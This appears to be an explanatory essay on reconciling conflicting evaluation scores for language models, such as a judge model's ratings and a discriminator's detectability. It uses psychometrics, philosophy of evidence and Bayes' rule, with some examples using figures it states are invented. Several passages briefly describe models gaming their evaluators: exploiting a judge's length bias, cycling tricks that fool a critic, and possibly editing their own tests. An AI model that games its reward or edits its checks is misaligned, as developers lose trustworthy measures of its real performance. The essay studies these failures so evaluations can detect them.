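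Human annotators also compared three GAD students with the models before training and with the fine-tuned versions. In almost all comparisons, the GAD student won more than half the time and lost less than 30% of the time. These results are better evidence of improvement than GPT-4o's score alone, although annotators can also favor longer answers.

GAD trained without a judge, but Ye and colleagues used one, GPT-4o, to choose the final models. They saved a version every 50 steps and kept the one with the highest GPT-4o score among those of acceptable length. A developer who had only the discriminator might have chosen a worse version. Selecting by GPT-4o's score also makes that score weaker as independent evidence.

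RARO improved accuracy in mathematics, whereas Damani and colleagues' discriminator failed to improve program repair. RARO's critic had two advantages. It could reason before answering, and it saw the expert's answer next to the model's. When a problem has one right answer, a final answer that differs from the expert's must be wrong, so the comparison works almost like a verifier. With the smallest model, removing the critic's reasoning lowered accuracy on mathematics from 41.3% to 35.9%, and having the critic judge single answers instead of pairs lowered it to 36.9%.

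The critic was also useful as a judge after training. Cai and colleagues had the smallest model write 16 answers to each problem and used the critic to choose between them in a knockout tournament, which raised accuracy to 53.6%. The critic was trained to identify expert answers, but in mathematics it had learned enough to pick out the better of the model's answers.

RARO was less stable on poetry, which has no single right answer. The rewards for the model and the critic oscillated during training, and so did the scores on separate validation prompts, although the general trend was upward. Cai and colleagues don't know how much of the oscillation comes from poems being good in different ways and how much from a fault in training. They note that the critic may reward very different answers at different stages, so its scores from different stages aren't comparable.

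Without stored examples, the model in RARO also cycled through tricks that fooled the critic, the problem Damani and colleagues guard against. Its accuracy on mathematics fell to 35.4%, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning. Cai and colleagues also found it important to let the critic return a tie. When the critic must choose between two equally good answers, its choice is random, so the model learns from random rewards.

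GAN-RM, a method for image models described in *Fake it till You Make it* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), needs far fewer reference examples. The researchers use a few hundred images to represent what the user wants, and train a discriminator to tell them from a model's ordinary output. They report that the discriminator's scores work both for choosing the best of several images and for further training.

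The user normally supplies high-quality images, so resemblance to them can serve as a measure of quality. But the images don't have to match the prompts given to the model, so if most of them were landscapes, the discriminator might reward landscapes instead of good images. *Fake it till You Make it* also describes using the trained discriminator to label more of the model's output as good or bad, then training on those labels. Any mistaken preference for landscapes could then enter the new labels and grow stronger.

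GAD and RARO also depend on a balance between the model and its discriminator. GAD worked best when both had the same number of parameters, and a larger discriminator didn't improve the model. Without initial training, GAD's discriminator gave such poor feedback that the model barely improved. RARO needed more training steps than training with a verifier to reach similar accuracy on the puzzles. Damani and colleagues reduced their method's instability through careful engineering but did not eliminate it. They leave noisy verifiers and small sets of demonstrations to future work.

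## Finding which score is wrong and deciding how much weight each deserves

When the two scores conflict, at least one of them has stopped tracking the target. Developers can often find out which one by running further tests, and they can use probability theory to combine the remaining evidence.

### What a conflict refutes

Suppose the story company assumes that a higher score from the judge always means better stories, and that higher detectability always means worse ones. Version J scored higher on both, so at least one assumption must be false. Both might be false, and logic alone isn't enough to tell.

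The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about experiments in 1906. A physicist who tests a hypothesis also relies on theories about the instruments, so a failed prediction shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of those theories is false.

A score can fail to track the target and still be accurate, as the optimal discriminator's did in the four-source example.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, listed three possible explanations when two psychological tests of the same trait disagree. Both tests may be inadequate, one may measure something else, or the trait may not be a single thing. The third explanation could apply here if "better stories" means both more enjoyable and more natural, because a model can gain one quality while losing the other. No test of the scores would then settle the disagreement, and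 the company would have to decide which quality it wants more.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists cannot observe honesty or intelligence directly, so they needed a way to check whether a test has *construct validity*, meaning that it measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies the idea to benchmarks for language models. Construct validity includes content validity, which is whether a test covers every important aspect of the thing it measures. If the company cares about diversity across stories, scores from a judge who reads one story at a time lack content validity. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which slightly less than half had no justification or evidence of construct validity.

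Campbell and Fiske asked for two kinds of evidence. A test has *convergent validity* if it agrees with a very different test of the same trait. It has *discriminant validity* if it doesn't agree too closely with tests of other traits. Both are necessary because every score reflects the method as well as the trait. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings may have reflected little more than whether classmates liked the child.

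A judge's score and a discriminator's score differ in both what they measure and how they measure it, so the correlation between them is hard to interpret. The company could separate these two differences by having a language model and a panel of readers each rate the same stories for quality and for how likely they are to be human-written. The correlations below are invented.

| Ratings compared | Correlation |
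|---|---|
| Quality, model and readers | 0.20 |
| Human authorship, model and readers | 0.25 |
| Quality and human authorship, both rated by the model | −0.60 |
| Quality and human authorship, both rated by readers | 0.30 |

The model's quality ratings match its own guesses about authorship much more closely than they match the readers' quality ratings. It gives higher marks to stories it takes for machine-written, while readers do the opposite. Without the readers' ratings, the company couldn't have told whether the −0.60 came from a biased judge or from human stories that were worse.

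Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied these ideas to 56 benchmarks and 53 language models. They checked whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models similarly. BBQ, a social bias benchmark, resembled reasoning benchmarks more than other bias benchmarks. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons poorly, and the accuracy score doesn't distinguish the two.

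Their most relevant result for developers is that a shared scoring method predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did, among benchmarks for reasoning, reading comprehension and refusal of harmful requests. When they divided the methods into model judges and everything else, the coefficient was 0.53 for a shared method and −0.06 for a shared concept, which is no evidence that a shared concept had any effect. When they also separated multiple-choice questions from free answers, both mattered, but a shared method still had about twice the effect (0.28 against 0.14).

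These are correlations among rankings of whole models, and Desai and colleagues did not control for general ability, which can make unrelated benchmarks agree. The result is still a reason for developers to be cautious when two model judges agree. Agreement between a model judge and human readers is stronger evidence, because their methods have less in common.

### The objection that no general rule exists

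Scientists tend to trust a result more when several independent methods support it, which philosophers call *robustness*. Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, objects that different methods usually disagree, and that scientists have no general rule for combining their results when they do. One method may support a hypothesis that another contradicts, or the results may be in such different terms that comparing them requires further assumptions. A developer whose discriminator and judge disagree has both problems, and can't tell from the scores alone whether a 25-point rise in win rate outweighs a 15-point rise in the discriminator's accuracy.

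Stegenga's example is the spread of influenza. Doctors' experience suggested people caught it through close contact, while mathematical models and some experiments suggested it could travel through the air. Health authorities had to choose between cheap surgical masks and expensive fitted ones. British guidance from 2007 appealed to the "balance of evidence" without explaining how to weigh the evidence.

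He also draws on the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's distinction between the quality of evidence and its relevance. A discriminator's accuracy on 20,000 stories has a standard error of less than half a percentage point, but that accuracy may have little to do with whether customers enjoy the stories. The opinions of twelve customers are much less precise but much more relevant. There is no general formula for how many customers it takes to outweigh the discriminator.

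Hey (2015), in *Robust and Discordant Evidence*, answers Stegenga by defending robustness as an aim of scientific inquiry. On that view, a conflict gives researchers a reason to keep working until they understand it. Because assumptions about a test's reliability may be wrong, Staley (2004), in *Robust evidence and secure evidence claims*, distinguishes the strength of evidence from its security. He argues that another test can make a claim more secure by providing "second-order evidence" or a back-up. For the story company, second-order evidence would be about the judge or the discriminator, such as a test of whether the judge favors long stories.

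Lehtinen's *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* develops rules for how modelers and experimenters should update their conditional probabilities as new results arrive. Rules of this kind answer part of the objection by providing a way to combine evidence once someone has supplied the probabilities. But those probabilities depend on how reliable and relevant each test is, and Stegenga says scientists lack a general way to assess that.

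The objection is less serious for a developer than for science as a whole, because a developer's rule doesn't have to work for both influenza and particle physics. The story company needs a rule only for its own judge, discriminator and readers, and it can test all three.

### Six checks

The checks below run roughly from cheapest to most expensive. Each can show that a particular score is at fault.

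| Check | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the discriminator on each version's current output | The change in accuracy disappears | The old detector was out of date |
| Use the judge as a discriminator | The judge's choices imply a higher accuracy than the discriminator achieved | The discriminator is missing a difference |
| Equalize length and formatting | The judge's gain disappears | The judge was rewarding length or formatting |
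| Equalize length and formatting | The change in the discriminator's accuracy disappears | The discriminator was relying on length or formatting |
| Change the judge | Unrelated judges and human readers see no gain | The first judge has a bias, or training exploited it |
| Score several outputs per prompt | The outputs resemble one another more than human ones do | The judge missed a loss of diversity |
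| Add a measure nearer the target | Experts or customers see no benefit | The judge overestimated the improvement |
| Add a measure nearer the target | Experts or customers see a clear benefit | The rise in detectability was harmless for this purpose |

**Retraining.** A frozen detector's accuracy can rise even when a model's text has become hardly any easier to detect. Suppose the company had used only a commercial detector, which was right 70% of the time about the original model and 90% about Version J. It then trained a new discriminator for each version, with the same design and amount of data, and these were right 93% and 94% of the time. The original model was therefore almost as easy to detect as Version J. Version J's text had only moved closer to the kind of machine text that the commercial detector could already recognize.

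**The judge as a discriminator.** Version D's win rate was 12%, so the judge preferred the human story in 88% of pairs. By the AUROC bound, TV is at least 0.51 and the best discriminator would be right at least 75% of the time. The company's discriminator was right only 60% of the time, so it missed a difference that the judge could detect. The original model's best possible accuracy was at least 80%. The company therefore can't tell whether Version D is any closer to human writing than the original, although the discriminator's scores suggested a large improvement. This assumes that the two scores meet the conditions for comparing them. For Version J, the check reveals almost nothing, because a 45% win rate implies only that the best accuracy is at least about 53%.

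**Length and formatting.** *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that superficial fluency or verbosity can raise a score without any improvement in the skill being measured. The company could convert all stories to plain text and compare only stories of similar length. If Version J's win rate then fell from 45% to 28% while the original's stayed at 20%, length and formatting would account for 17 points of Version J's 25-point gain over the original. Matching stories by length is safer than shortening long ones, although it leaves out stories that have no match.

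A second language model is a weak check on the first if developers trained it to reproduce the first one's verdicts. Stegenga cites a similar argument that scientists often calibrate new laboratory techniques against existing ones, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems. The company should also use human judges who don't know where the stories came from. It may need both experts and members of the general public, because the two groups can disagree about which text is better.

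**Several outputs per prompt.** Suppose the company asks Version J for 16 stories about a lighthouse. The judge prefers every one to a typical human story, but the keeper turns out to be a ghost in 11 of them, compared with 2 of 16 human stories. Here the rise in detectability was a useful warning of repetition.

**A measure nearer the target.** *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that a reliable benchmark is only a means of estimating a capability. The company could give stories to editors without saying which model wrote them, and record how much the editors change before publication. It could also measure how many customers finish each story. If 60% finish the original model's stories and 66% finish Version J's, the company would need about 1,000 readers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. Such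 tests are too slow to run for every small change to a model, but an occasional one can show how far to trust the discriminator's and judge's scores.

Finishing a story is also a proxy, since a cliffhanger can keep people reading a story they don't like. And a developer who runs enough checks will eventually find one that supports the version they prefer. The company should therefore decide, before running the checks, which results would count against which score.

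### Combining the scores with Bayes' rule

After the checks, the company may still have two imperfect scores that disagree. It can combine them using Bayes' rule if it can estimate how often each score moves when the stories really improve and when they don't. The figures in this example are invented.

Before looking at the scores, the company gives Version J a 0.5 probability of being a real improvement. It estimates the chance of seeing each result as follows.

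| Result | If the improvement is real | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Higher judge's score | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Higher detectability | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Dividing the first figure by the second gives the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how strongly a result supports a real improvement. It is 2.67 for the judge's score and 0.57 for detectability. A ratio above 1 raises the probability of a real improvement, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

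If the two scores are independent given the truth, their ratios multiply. This means that once we know whether the stories improved, learning one score tells us nothing more about the other. The calculation uses odds, and a probability of 0.5 is odds of 1:

posterior odds = 1 × (0.8 / 0.3) × (0.4 / 0.7) = 1.52

posterior probability = 1.52 / (1 + 1.52) = 0.60

The judge's score alone would have raised the probability that the model improved to 0.73. The rise in detectability lowers it to 0.60, so improvement is still slightly more likely than not.

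Now suppose the judge was also the training target. By Goodhart's law, its score may rise whether or not the stories improve. If the chance of a rise is 0.95 either way, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the judge's score provides no evidence. The posterior odds are then 0.57, a probability of 0.36, so the company should now think Version J probably isn't an improvement, even though the scores are the same as before.

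A blind test with readers could change that conclusion. Suppose readers would prefer Version J with probability 0.7 if it were better and 0.2 if it weren't. If they prefer it, the odds that it is better rise by a factor of 3.5, from 0.57 to 2, which is a probability of 0.67.

The hardest part is estimating the probabilities. The company could look at past changes for which it ran blind tests with readers. Suppose ten of those changes brought no real improvement, but the judge's score still rose after three of them. That gives the 0.3 in the table, but with only ten cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. The posterior probability for Version J could then range from 0.87 down to 0.41, even if all the other figures were exact.

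With the other figures fixed, the posterior probability that the model has improved falls below 0.5 if the judge's score rises after more than about 46% of changes that bring no improvement. The company's further tests should therefore check whether the judge's false-alarm rate is above or below that level.

### When agreement misleads

Two scores can also agree because they share a fault. Stegenga describes a case from cell biology in which several ways of preparing samples for an electron microscope all showed a structure that scientists now consider an artifact. Other scholars dispute this account, but the general risk doesn't depend on it.

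Suppose the judge's score rises and the stories also become harder to tell from human ones. For simplicity, any result other than a rise in detectability counts as a fall. With the probabilities above, a fall has probability 0.6 if the improvement is real and 0.3 if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 2. Combining this with the judge's ratio of 2.67 gives a probability of 0.84 that the improvement is real.

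But suppose human stories are longer than the original model's, the judge favors long stories, and the discriminator has learned that short stories usually come from the model. If the new version only writes longer stories, both scores will get better, and it would be a mistake to count them as two separate pieces of evidence. If stories become longer in 80% of real improvements and 30% of other changes, and both scores respond only to length, the two results together give a single ratio of 2.67, so the probability of a real improvement is 0.73 instead of 0.84. If training makes stories longer 95% of the time whether or not they improve, the two scores provide no evidence and the probability stays at 0.5.

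Equalizing length would reveal this problem, but a developer might not think to do so, because nothing appears wrong. It makes sense to run at least some of the checks even when the scores agree, especially before a major release.

### Literary imitation before and after fine-tuning

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports a real case in which both scores improved. The researchers asked writers from leading American creative writing programs to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, including 20 samples of the author's work. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's complete works.

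Twenty-eight of the trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The table shows how often they preferred the AI passage and how often two commercial detectors flagged it.

| Measure | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by Pangram | 97% | 3% |
| Flagged by GPTZero | 91% | 0% |
| Experts preferred the AI's writing quality | About 27% | 58% |
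| General readers preferred the AI's writing quality | About 57% | 70% |
| Experts found the AI closer to the author's style | About 29% | 74% |
| General readers found the AI closer to the author's style | About 51% | 80% |

The approximate figures are converted from odds ratios. Chakrabarty and colleagues divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. When there are only two passages to choose from, this ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. Their ratio of 0.13 for the experts therefore corresponds to choosing the human passage about 73% of the time, not to preferring it by almost eight to one. The same conversion matches the percentages they report for the fine-tuned models.

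Before fine-tuning, whether the discriminator and the quality judges disagreed depended on who was judging quality. Pangram could easily identify the prompted models' passages, which experts thought were worse than the human ones and general readers thought were better. The general readers also agreed very little among themselves about quality, with a kappa of 0.08 compared with 0.41 for the experts (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

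After fine-tuning, the AI passages were harder to detect and both groups preferred them, but the models did not necessarily match the human writers. Pangram flagged about one of the fine-tuned models' 30 passages and none of the human ones, so its balanced accuracy was only about 52%. But general readers preferred the AI's writing in 70% of comparisons, which implies that the best discriminator would be right at least 61% of the time. Both figures come from a small sample, with one passage per fine-tuned model, but they suggest that Pangram missed differences that readers could detect. Training a new discriminator on the fine-tuned models' output would have been a better test, but nobody did this.

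Fine-tuning may not account for the whole improvement. The prompted passages covered 50 authors and came from three models, while the fine-tuned ones covered 30 authors and came only from GPT-4o. Fine-tuning raised the preference for the AI's writing quality for 24 of those 30 authors, so the choice of authors can't explain all of the improvement. The researchers also had GPT-4o correct grammar and inconsistencies in the fine-tuned output, and generated a new passage when one left out required content.

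### What the mediation analysis can support

Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that the experts changed their minds because fine-tuning removed telltale habits such as clichés. To count the clichés, they had a Claude model list possible clichés in each passage, and two researchers independently decided which were real. They used *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of the relationship between two variables is explained by a third variable. Before fine-tuning, the density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of the relationship between Pangram's score and the experts' preferences. Afterwards it accounted for 1.3%, which was not significantly different from zero.

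This is evidence that clichés played some part, but it doesn't show that removing them caused the reversal. Even before fine-tuning, clichés explained less than 20% of the relationship, and all three style features together explained about 25%.

Pangram's score may also have done little more than label passages as human or AI, because it was near 0 for almost all human passages and near 1 for almost all those by prompted models. Consistent with this, moving from 0 to 1 on Pangram's scale multiplied the odds that an expert would prefer a passage for its quality by about 0.13, the same as the odds ratio for AI against human authorship. If the score mostly separates AI from human writing, its relationship with preference can't show which features of the AI writing the experts disliked.

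The drop to 1.3% is also hard to interpret. After fine-tuning, nearly every passage had a low score, which left little variation for clichés or anything else to explain. Readers never saw Pangram's score, so it could not have influenced their choices directly.

Editors could test the explanation more directly by removing the clichés from the prompted models' passages, leaving everything else alone, and asking experts to compare the edited passages with the human ones again. If the experts' preference for human writing largely disappeared, clichés would be the main cause. The mediation analysis also applies only to experts, since general readers didn't penalize detectable text.

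### Weights for different purposes

Likelihood ratios depend on the target, so the same pair of results can mean different things to developers with different targets. The table below uses invented figures. In every row, the quality score and detectability both rise, and the prior probability of improvement is 0.5.

| Purpose | Ratio for a higher quality score | Ratio for higher detectability | Probability of real improvement |
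|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems, with a reliable verifier | 9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Open-ended writing | 2.67 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Simulating people | 1 | 0.125 | 0.11 |

For **problem solving**, a good verifier deserves most of the weight, because a proof or program that works is just as good if it looks nothing like what a person would write. The ratio of 9 assumes that the verifier's score rises after 90% of real improvements and only 10% of other changes. If the model can edit its own tests, the ratio may fall to 1. Resemblance to human work deserves more weight when people have to read and maintain the result, as in Damani and colleagues' program-repair task.

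For open-ended writing, neither score deserves much confidence. Readers judging blind should usually count for more than a model judge, and a company's own customers should count for more than readers in general. A literary magazine might give more weight to experts, while a company selling entertainment might give more to the public. The discriminator is most useful as a warning of problems that judges overlook, such as a loss of diversity. Its warning should count for less if the checks show that the text became easier to detect because of punctuation or better plots.

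Blind ratings may also miss part of what readers value. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, many of the writers who learned that they had preferred AI text responded that the value of writing lies in its process and intention rather than its aesthetic quality. If customers agree, they are paying partly for a story's human origin, which a blind test can't measure. Chakrabarty and colleagues leave open whether their readers would have the same preferences if they knew which passages came from an AI.

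When the goal is to simulate people, a retrained discriminator that sees the whole conversation deserves most of the weight. A higher quality score isn't evidence of improvement for this goal, but the judge can still help if the developer checks whether it gives the model scores similar to those it gives real people.

Campbell and Fiske observed that whether something counts as a trait or an unwanted effect of the method depends on what the tester intends to measure. For example, a tendency to agree with every question spoils one personality test but is what another is designed to measure. Similarly, a developer who wants polished stories can correct typing errors before comparing two models, but one who wants to simulate customers should leave them in.
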